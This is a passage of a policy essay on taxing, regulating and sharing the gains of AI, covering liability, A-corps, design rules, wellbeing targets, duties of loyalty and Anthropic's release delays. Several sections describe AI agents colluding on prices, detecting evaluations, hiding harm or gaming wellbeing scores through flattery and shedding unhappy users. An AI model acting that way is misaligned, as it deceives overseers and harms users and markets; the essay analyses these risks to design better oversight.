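Other critics reject special taxes on AI altogether. Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, compares a tax on computing power to taxing ladders to protect people who climb trees with their bare hands. Michel (2026), in *Senator Wyden’s AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100 Percent*, argues that a Senate proposal could stop companies from building data centres, and that the public would lose the economic gains. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*, prefers broad taxes on consumption, and Gordon and Patel prefer heavier taxes on income from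 capital. Either tax could fund help for displaced workers, but it would not make a harmful product less profitable than a good one. Pinter's result that a charge on AI capacity can help in one industry and do harm in another is also a reason for caution.

### Making firms pay afterwards

Liability can deter tricks that no legislator thought of, because it needs only a rule that whoever causes damage must pay for it, while a tax needs a rate before any harm occurs. Liability makes harm to customers and outsiders reduce profit, as long as someone can show what happened.

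Suppose a firm's AI agent has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing £10 million of damage. A safety check that costs £40,000 would reduce the chance to 0.4 per cent, preventing an average of £60,000 of damage a year. The check is worthwhile for society, but whether the firm runs it depends on how much of the damage it expects to pay for.

| Situation | What the check saves the firm | Does the firm pay £40,000 for it? |
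|---|---|---|
| The firm pays for all the damage | £60,000 | Yes |
| Victims can prove the cause half the time | £30,000 | No |
| The firm has only £2 million | £12,000 | No |
| Two million people lose £5 each and one in ten claims | £6,000 | No |

Courts can correct for unproved cases by awarding extra damages when victims win. Class actions, in which one lawsuit covers many victims, help with losses too small to sue over. Neither helps when the firm cannot pay the damages, but compulsory insurance can. An insurer that must cover the full £10 million can cut the premium by up to £60,000 for a firm that carries out the check.

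Catalini and colleagues expect companies to sell guarantees on an AI's work and pay when it goes wrong. But agents built on the same model can fail together. If an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with an independent 1 per cent chance per year of a £1 million claim, it can expect to pay about £10 million a year, and rarely more than £20 million. If the claims would instead all come from one shared fault, with the same 1 per cent chance of occurring, the average is still £10 million a year, but the insurer has a 1 per cent chance each year of a £1 billion bill.

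Insurers also need a way to tell safe agents from dangerous ones. Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, suggest testing agents with games that economists have long used to study people. An agent might decide how much of the money entrusted to it to return, or repeatedly set prices against a rival. In one simulation, two copies of GPT-4o told not to undermine profits gradually raised their prices to the monopoly level. A version that Chen and colleagues trained on examples of moral reasoning resisted stable collusion. The same training made the model much harder to trick into unsafe answers but did not reduce how often it made things up, so passing one test is only weak evidence that an agent will avoid some other kinds of failure.

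A firm could add software that recognises the famous games and plays them fairly. Chen and colleagues would therefore vary the payoffs and wording, and treat any attempt to detect a test as cheating. This should catch an agent that has memorised fair answers, but may miss one that can recognise even new tests. Their proposal also includes a "safe harbour", under which courts would presume that a developer whose model passed was not negligent unless the victim showed otherwise. That would encourage testing but weaken the main advantage of liability, which is that it covers harms the tests did not anticipate.

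### An AI agent that can be sued

Sometimes no person is well placed to prevent the harm. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone who lets an AI speed up their home internet. The AI makes 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one decided to use that connection or whom it was working for. People who use agents also have a reason to keep their agents' actions untraceable, since nobody can sue them over actions that can't be traced.

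Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the A-corp, owned by people and run by AI agents. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Each of its actions would carry a digital certificate, so a victim could trace the action to the company and its human owners. An A-corp that lost a case would lose money and computing power, which its agents need for almost any goal. Even agents that weren't conscious or didn't care about the law would therefore have reason to avoid causing damage and to keep out other agents that might cause it.

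The idea is untested. An agent could put its riskiest work in an A-corp with almost nothing to lose, much as human owners use subsidiaries, so the law would probably have to require insurance or minimum capital. Selection could also work against the purpose, because the A-corps that thrive will be those that keep their money, including any that are good at hiding harm. The law professor Lynn LoPucki wanted to ban companies run by algorithms because he thought they would be useful mainly for crime. People who worry about gradual disempowerment also object that A-corps would help AI agents build up resources.

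### Rules about addictive and manipulative design

Design rules can apply before anyone is harmed. They mostly address the link between wellbeing and choice by removing features that lead people to use a product more than they intended. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms must assess and reduce risks to their users' wellbeing, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover. In 2024, after the Commission opened a case, TikTok agreed to withdraw a scheme in the EU that rewarded people for watching videos. In February 2026 the Commission took the preliminary view that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations break the law, and that its screen-time reminders are too easy to dismiss. The Commission has also been planning a Digital Fairness Act, which would address addictive and manipulative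 design more widely through consumer law.

In the United States, a federal law protects platforms from most claims about what their users post, so people who sue over social media have focused on design. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their products as a child. That week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer protection law. Six million dollars is trivial for companies this large, but a thousand such awards would cost $6 billion. Juries rule on particular cases, so these verdicts do not settle the dispute about average effects on young people.

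States have also begun to regulate companion chatbots, which simulate friends or partners. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Every three hours, companies must also remind users they know are children that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. New York has had similar rules on suicide and reminders since November 2025.

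Checking whether a reminder appeared is much easier than checking whether it helped. A chatbot could tell a lonely teenager that it is only a machine and that it will miss her while she is away, and still comply. An earlier draft of the Californian law would also have restricted unpredictable rewards, which keep people engaged as slot machines do, but legislators removed that part.

A ban is simpler when a product has almost no legitimate use. An EU ban on AI apps that create fake nude images of real people began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). Regulators can enforce it without estimating wellbeing. Drawing the line will be harder for general image tools that can produce such pictures when a user words the request cleverly.

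### When the rule becomes the target

Firms can game a regulator's test, as carmakers have done for decades. Volkswagen installed software that turned the pollution controls fully on only when it detected an emissions test. On the road, some of its diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

Firms can also do well on a test without fully achieving its purpose, even if they don't cheat. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US body funded by insurers, began testing how well cars protect the driver in crashes that hit the front corner on the driver's side. Carmakers strengthened that side. In 2016 the institute tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings, and only one protected the passenger as well as the driver. The institute then began to rate passenger protection too.

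The choice of crash-test dummy may have had a similar effect. For decades the main dummy represented an average man. Jason Forman and colleagues found in 2019 that women wearing seat belts had 73 per cent higher odds of serious injury than men in comparable frontal crashes. The insurance institute later attributed much of the gap to women driving smaller and lighter cars, so the dummy explains at most part of it.

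An AI that designs products could find such gaps much faster. If a rule limited autoplay, the AI could test thousands of other ways to keep people watching and choose one the rule did not cover. Regulators can respond by running unannounced tests, measuring what happens to real users, and using their own AI to look for gaps.

Buyers can gain when firms game a rule. Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, studied the growing gap between European cars' official carbon emissions and their emissions on the road. Gaming misled buyers about fuel costs, but it also saved carmakers money, and they passed much of the saving on to buyers through lower prices. In most of their simulations, buyers gained overall, although the policy achieved less for the climate.

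### Whether regulation costs more than it saves

Critics of regulation argue that its greatest harm is invisible because it consists of products that nobody makes. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) studied the Google Play store around the time the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. About a third of apps left the store, and launches of new apps fell by half. Janssen and colleagues estimate that consumer surplus from apps fell by about a third in the long run. The estimate excludes the value of better privacy, which was the law's purpose, but the loss is large enough that the burden of proof should fall on anyone who claims such rules do little economic harm.

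The European Commission's 2024 review of consumer law reached a more favourable conclusion. It estimated that harmful online practices cost consumers at least €7.9 billion a year, while businesses spent no more than €737 million a year complying with the law. The comparison is incomplete because compliance costs leave out products that firms never launched, and a new rule would prevent only part of the harm.

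Rules can also protect the large companies they are meant to restrain, since those companies can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over more customers than smaller competitors can. Irwin and colleagues would exempt smaller AI companies from a token tax for this reason. But an exemption encourages companies to stay just below the threshold or split in two.

A mistaken rule does less damage if people can opt out of it. If a law required autoplay to be off by default, people who enjoy it could turn it on in a few seconds, whereas a ban would take it away from them. The time limits in the 2020 phone study were also voluntary, and they reduced use. Firms would still try to defeat such a default, for example by asking users every evening to turn autoplay back on, so the law would also have to limit how often they could ask.

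## New measures, duties of loyalty and wider ownership

Taxes and design rules make some ways of earning profit more expensive, but firms still pursue it. Other proposals would change what governments and firms aim for, whom an AI has to serve, or who receives the profit.

### Wellbeing as a goal of government

Governments judge their performance by GDP. In May 2026 the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, appointed by the UN Secretary-General, proposed a wider set of 31 indicators in *Counting What Counts*, including life satisfaction, loneliness, healthy life expectancy, time spent on unpaid care and the richest 1 per cent's share of wealth. The report gives AI as a reason to look beyond GDP, since AI could bring much faster productivity growth and mass unemployment at the same time. A government that tracked loneliness as well as output would at least notice if both were rising.

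With 31 numbers, it is hard to tell whether a country is better off when some improve and others get worse. The experts considered adding a headline figure, such as household income adjusted for inequality, but could not agree on one. A simple version of that adjustment multiplies average income by 1 − G, where G is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has everything. Suppose AI raises average income by a quarter, from £40,000 to £50,000, but also raises the Gini coefficient from 0.30 to 0.45. Adjusted income then falls from £28,000 to £27,500.

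A broader index would need a weight for each component. If income improves by 10 points and loneliness worsens by 8, an index that weights them equally rises by 1 point, but one that gives loneliness 60 per cent of the weight falls by 0.8. The experts acknowledge that any choice of weights involves value judgements. According to the UN (2026), talks aimed at a General Assembly resolution resumed in November, with views still divided on whether to have a headline number.

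Some governments already use wellbeing to decide how to spend money. In its 2019 Wellbeing Budget, New Zealand's government asked departments to show how their plans would improve people's lives, and made mental health a priority. Britain publishes 59 measures of national wellbeing every year and seven headline measures every quarter, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026). British Treasury guidance suggests valuing a one-point rise in one person's life satisfaction, on a 0–10 scale and lasting a year, at about £13,000 in 2019 prices. If a £2 million scheme raised the life satisfaction of 1,000 people by 0.2 points for a year, officials could count £2.6 million of benefits, even if the scheme earned no money.

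Two former heads of government, Jakobsdóttir and Sturgeon (2026), argue in *Countries Need to Look Beyond GDP* that economic policy should focus on wellbeing. They point out that GDP rises when someone cleans up an oil spill. It is hard to tell how much wellbeing budgets achieve, because nobody knows what the same ministers would have spent without them.

### How a life satisfaction target would fail

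The Treasury's £13,000 figure helps officials compare plans. If a government instead paid an AI company £13,000 for each one-point gain in life satisfaction among its assistant's users, measured a year after they joined, the payment would invite the same gaming as any other target.

The company could earn a lot by recruiting people at a low point in their lives. Suppose average satisfaction is 7, and the gap between a person's score and that average typically shrinks by 40 per cent in a year. People who join with a score of 3 would then average 4.6 a year later without any help, and the company would receive £20,800 for each of them.

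If the government instead paid for a high average score, the company could gain by losing its unhappiest users. Suppose 100 users have an average score of 6.5, and the ten least satisfied average 3. If those ten leave, the average rises to about 6.9, though nobody's life has improved. An assistant could also persuade users to expect less, or ask for their rating just after telling them how well they were doing. A highly capable AI could discover all these methods by trial and error, without anyone intending to cheat.

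A lottery would solve the recruitment problem. The government could offer the assistant to a random half of applicants, and pay only for the difference between the two halves. To stop the company from shedding unhappy users, statisticians would have to survey everyone who joined, including those who left.

Using several measures also helps if their errors are independent. If each error has four times the variance of real wellbeing, averaging four measures cuts the error variance to a quarter, which raises the real share of an apparent gain from a fifth to a half. But the same flattery may inflate the answers to four questions about mood, so it would be better to combine a survey with other evidence, such as how well people sleep and how often they see their friends.

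Auditors could also check a random sample of users two years later. The results would arrive too late to guide the assistant's daily training, but it would be harder to tune the assistant's behaviour to a check that was not part of that training.

A measure is safest from manipulation when nobody's income depends on it. No department loses money when Britain's loneliness figures get worse, so departments have little reason to manipulate the figures, but also little reason to act on them. As a compromise, a government could respond to a bad score with an investigation instead of a fine. This is consistent with the argument that incentives should be weak where measurement is poor.

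### Products that people endorse on reflection

Firms have tried to give their algorithms better goals too. In 2018 Facebook changed its news feed to favour "meaningful social interactions", partly because research had linked talking with friends to greater wellbeing than passive scrolling. It scored posts for meaningfulness, giving one point for a like and up to 30 for a substantial comment. Angry arguments produce many such comments, and Facebook's researchers later warned that publishers and political parties were posting more outrage because it spread further.

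An alternative is to ask people what they want to see. Smitha Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking showed people a greater number of angry and hostile political posts than a chronological feed did. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced the hostility, but may also have shown them more posts from their own political side.

Laukkonen and colleagues argue that avoiding harm is too low a standard for AI assistants. An AI tutor can refuse every dangerous request and still teach very little. They want users and communities to choose what an assistant helps them become, and warn against treating wellbeing as a single quantity to maximise. For example, a student could ask her assistant to give hints before answers, and decide each month whether to keep that rule.

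This would bring the AI's goal closer to the user's wellbeing. The company could measure success by asking users a month later whether their time was well spent, which would capture some regrets that a thumbs-up button misses. But if it trained the assistant on the replies, the assistant might learn to make people feel their time was well spent even when it wasn't. The company would also have to accept less use from people who regretted the time they spent, and some rivals would not accept that.

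### Aiming for enough

O'Neill and colleagues object to maximising any single goal, whether GDP or a score given to an AI, and instead propose satisficing, which means reaching several thresholds at once. Their model is the economist Kate Raworth's Doughnut. Its inner edge marks the minimum people need of things such as health and education, and its outer edge marks the most the planet can bear. They would replace the goal of endless growth in rich countries with that of getting everyone between the two edges.

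Such limits address the problem of omitted attributes, because an AI that has to keep friendship or clean water above a threshold cannot sacrifice it for output. But someone still has to list the thresholds, and people can game them. Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach found that when Chicago's schools had to raise the share of pupils who reached a set standard, pupils in the middle made gains but the weakest made little or no progress. Teachers had good reason to concentrate on pupils who were close to passing. A capable AI might also take extreme steps to avoid ever falling below a threshold.

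O'Neill and colleagues would also limit resource use directly, for example by capping data centres' energy use. If chips become twice as efficient but people use them three times as much, energy use rises by half. A cap would prevent this, but it would not direct computing power to the best uses. Computing power would still go to the highest bidders, such as advertisers, who can usually outbid schools.

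The main reply is that growth pays for much of what people need. The High-Level Expert Group itself credits growth with helping governments fund health systems and schools, and indirectly with longer lives and fewer infant deaths. Its co-chair Kaushik Basu says in the UN's *Secretary-General’s High-Level Expert Group sets out a set of indicators* (2026) that moving beyond GDP does not mean giving up growth. If national income is £40,000 per person, a government that collects 40 per cent of it can spend £16,000 per person. After 30 years of growth at 2.4 per cent, the same tax rate would bring in about £32,600 per person.

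O'Neill and colleagues answer that extra income does little for wellbeing once people have met their needs. This claim fits long-run happiness trends better than it fits comparisons between countries, where satisfaction keeps rising with income. They also exaggerate when they warn that developers would be training AI to pursue exponential growth. Developers train AI on tasks and users' ratings, and growth affects AI mainly through the profits companies expect. But if rapid growth used up land and energy and disrupted the climate, higher tax revenue might not be able to replace what was lost.

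### A duty of loyalty for AI assistants

The law already requires some people to put another person's interests ahead of their own. A trustee who manages a child's inheritance must act for the child, and a doctor must recommend treatment for the patient's benefit. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed similar duties for companies that hold people's data. The case for such duties is even stronger for AI assistants, because they also make choices on their users' behalf.

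Courts have enforced duties of loyalty strictly. In *Keech v Sandford*, an English case of 1726, a man held the lease of a market in trust for a child. The landlord refused to renew the lease for the child, so the trustee took it for himself. The court made him hand over the lease and his profits, even though the child could not have had the lease.

The same rule would help the traveller whose assistant earns £5 by booking hotel A but costs her £3. She would struggle to prove the loss, and it would hardly be worth suing over. Under a duty of loyalty, she would only have to show that the company took a secret commission, and it would have to give up the £5. This would remove its reason to prefer hotel A without anyone having to estimate her welfare. However, if only one secret commission in five came to light, giving up the £5 when caught would cost the company an average of £1 per booking.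 To remove the profit, a court would need to add a £20 penalty in each detected case.

There is some evidence that such duties work. Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi compared American financial advisers who sold deferred annuities, a retirement product, under different state laws. Where advisers owed clients a duty of loyalty, risk-adjusted returns were about a quarter of a percentage point higher, or £250 a year on savings of £100,000.

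Companies could weaken the duty of loyalty by asking for consent. A trustee may profit from a conflict of interest if the beneficiary understands and agrees to it, so an AI company might hide a similar agreement in its terms of service. Lina Khan and David Pozen object more fundamentally that the directors of a company that earns its money from advertising already owe a duty to shareholders, who gain when users stay longer. Balkin replies that directors must obey the law before they pursue profit, so a legal duty to users would come first. Even then, a court would have to decide whether a flattering answer was disloyal to a user who had asked for it.

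Nor would loyalty stop a buyer's agent and a seller's agent from bargaining so hard that they lost a sale both people wanted.

### Whether public-benefit companies can hold back

A public-benefit company writes a social purpose into its charter. In Delaware, where many American companies register, its directors must balance that purpose with shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company affects. If the directors get the balance wrong, shareholders can sue but customers cannot. The shareholders suing must together own at least 2 per cent of the company's shares or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less.

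The law therefore lets directors hold back but puts little pressure on them to do so, and competition for money discourages it. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, added a profit-making arm in 2019 to pay for computing power, and turned that arm into a public-benefit company in 2025. O'Neill and colleagues would instead move the leading AI companies towards non-profit or collective ownership, but a non-profit would still have to pay for computing power.

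In November 2026, 11 days after its shares began trading, Anthropic, another public-benefit company, delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and began moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. These steps concerned safety more than users' wellbeing, but they show how much restraint such a company will exercise when it might lose business as a result.

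Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also raise standards. When people turn down a rival's job offer because Anthropic has a better safety practice, he asks them to tell the rival why, and writes that rivals then take more interest in the practice. He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

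In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which implies that the six-week delay itself postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei proposes that the law require an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate how such a wait would affect when superintelligence arrives.

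| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The estimates are uncertain, and their agreement is weak evidence because they come from the same model. But even the longer wait is much shorter than Amodei had hoped for in September, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate.

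Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But other news also affects share prices, and investors might react very differently to a delay that lasted years.

Competition sets a tighter limit on how long a company can wait. ABC News reports that Amodei called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead can wait six weeks and keep about half its lead. If it waits a year, it falls nine months behind, and companies that did not wait will decide how the most advanced AI behaves.

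This is a good argument for a law that binds every company, which Amodei wants too. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to his September proposals. But Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, and thinks Amodei in particular has too much power. Lifland adds that an American law alone could not gain the many years he thinks safety requires, because America's lead over China is too short.

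### Sharing the ownership of capital

Wider ownership would give households more spending power, so firms would have more reason to make what households want. In a public wealth fund, the government holds shares on everyone's behalf. A capital grant gives each person a stake of their own, and an income guarantee uses taxes to pay everyone.

In a hypothetical country with a national income of £40,000 per adult, capital receives 40 per cent, or £16,000. A fund that owns a quarter of the capital and pays out all its earnings gives each adult £4,000 a year. AI then triples national income and raises capital's share to 90 per cent, so capital earns £108,000 per adult. The table compares this boom with a slump in which capital earns half as much as at the start.

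| Yearly income per adult | At the start | After the boom | After the slump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public fund | £4,000 | £27,000 | £2,000 |
| Capital grant, shares kept | £4,000 | £27,000 | £2,000 |
| Capital grant, shares sold and the money spent | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Income guarantee, fixed at £4,000 | £4,000 | £4,000 | £4,000 |

Someone who sold their shares at the start would receive about £80,000 if investors expected a return of 5 per cent. They could use the money for a house deposit or lose it to a fraudster with a persuasive AI. A guarantee protects people in a slump, but they share in a boom only if politicians raise the guarantee.

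The fund would pay £27,000 only if it still owned a quarter of the capital. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, and private owners reinvest all their earnings while the fund pays out all of its own, the fund's share falls to 11 per cent after 20 years. The payment after the boom would then be about £12,000. If the fund reinvested half its earnings, its share would fall only to 17 per cent, but people would receive less in the meantime.

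Existing funds show that governments can manage shared wealth for decades. Norway's oil fund was worth about $2 trillion in 2025, more than $300,000 per Norwegian, and helps pay for public services. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce overall employment, though it increased part-time work. But the dividend is less secure than private property. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut it by about half to save money.

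Both places started with oil, whereas most governments would have to buy shares in AI companies or take them as tax. In 2021 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed that large American companies hand over shares worth 2.5 per cent of their value each year. If citizens kept all these shares, they would own about 22 per cent of each company after ten years.

Capital grants have a more modest record. The British government set up savings accounts for children born between 2002 and 2011, usually putting in £250, and hundreds of thousands of young adults have not claimed theirs.

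The cost of an income guarantee depends on its aim. Jackson and Kanik compare keeping displaced workers at their old level of consumption with sharing AI's gains equally. Suppose two equal-sized groups each earned 100 before AI. At first, the displaced group's pay falls to 60 and the other's rises to 150. Later, the displaced group earns 40 and the other earns 400. To keep the displaced group at 100, the government must take 27 per cent of the other group's pay at first but only 15 per cent later. To give both groups equal incomes, it must take 30 per cent at first and 45 per cent later. In Jackson and Kanik's model, if a single company controls AI, its profits are at first too small to compensate displaced workers but eventually become large enough.

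### What more money would leave untouched

In 1996 the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, in North Carolina, began sharing its casino's profits among its members. Randall Akee and colleagues found that an extra $4,000 a year for the poorest families kept their children in school for about a year longer. But the money came from gamblers, some of whom surely lost more than they had intended. A public fund with shares in an addictive app would face the same conflict, because citizens would receive higher dividends when users stayed up later.

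People with more money would also still be bad at judging products whose faults take years to appear. Someone who spends 48 minutes a day more than she would like on her phone might spend longer on it if she had an income but no job. College students who wished TikTok did not exist would still be afraid to quit while their peers stayed on it. And if every household in a city received £5,000 more a year but nobody could build more homes, landlords would take much of the money in higher rents.

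Cash helps most when people lack necessities, and its effect on how they feel may fade. In an American trial that began in 2020, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. Their stress and mental health improved markedly in the first year, but by the second year both were about the same as the comparison group's.

Money cannot fully replace a job either. Korinek points out that work comes with friends, routine and status, which people cannot buy separately. O'Neill and colleagues fear that a basic income would leave a "meaning vacuum". They would rather use the gains from AI to guarantee everyone a job in areas such as mental health support, teaching or restoring the environment. A government that measured success by the number of people employed could fill such a scheme with pointless work. Even useful jobs might feel like a pretence if everyone knew that AI could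 do them better, though many volunteers enjoy work that a professional would finish sooner.
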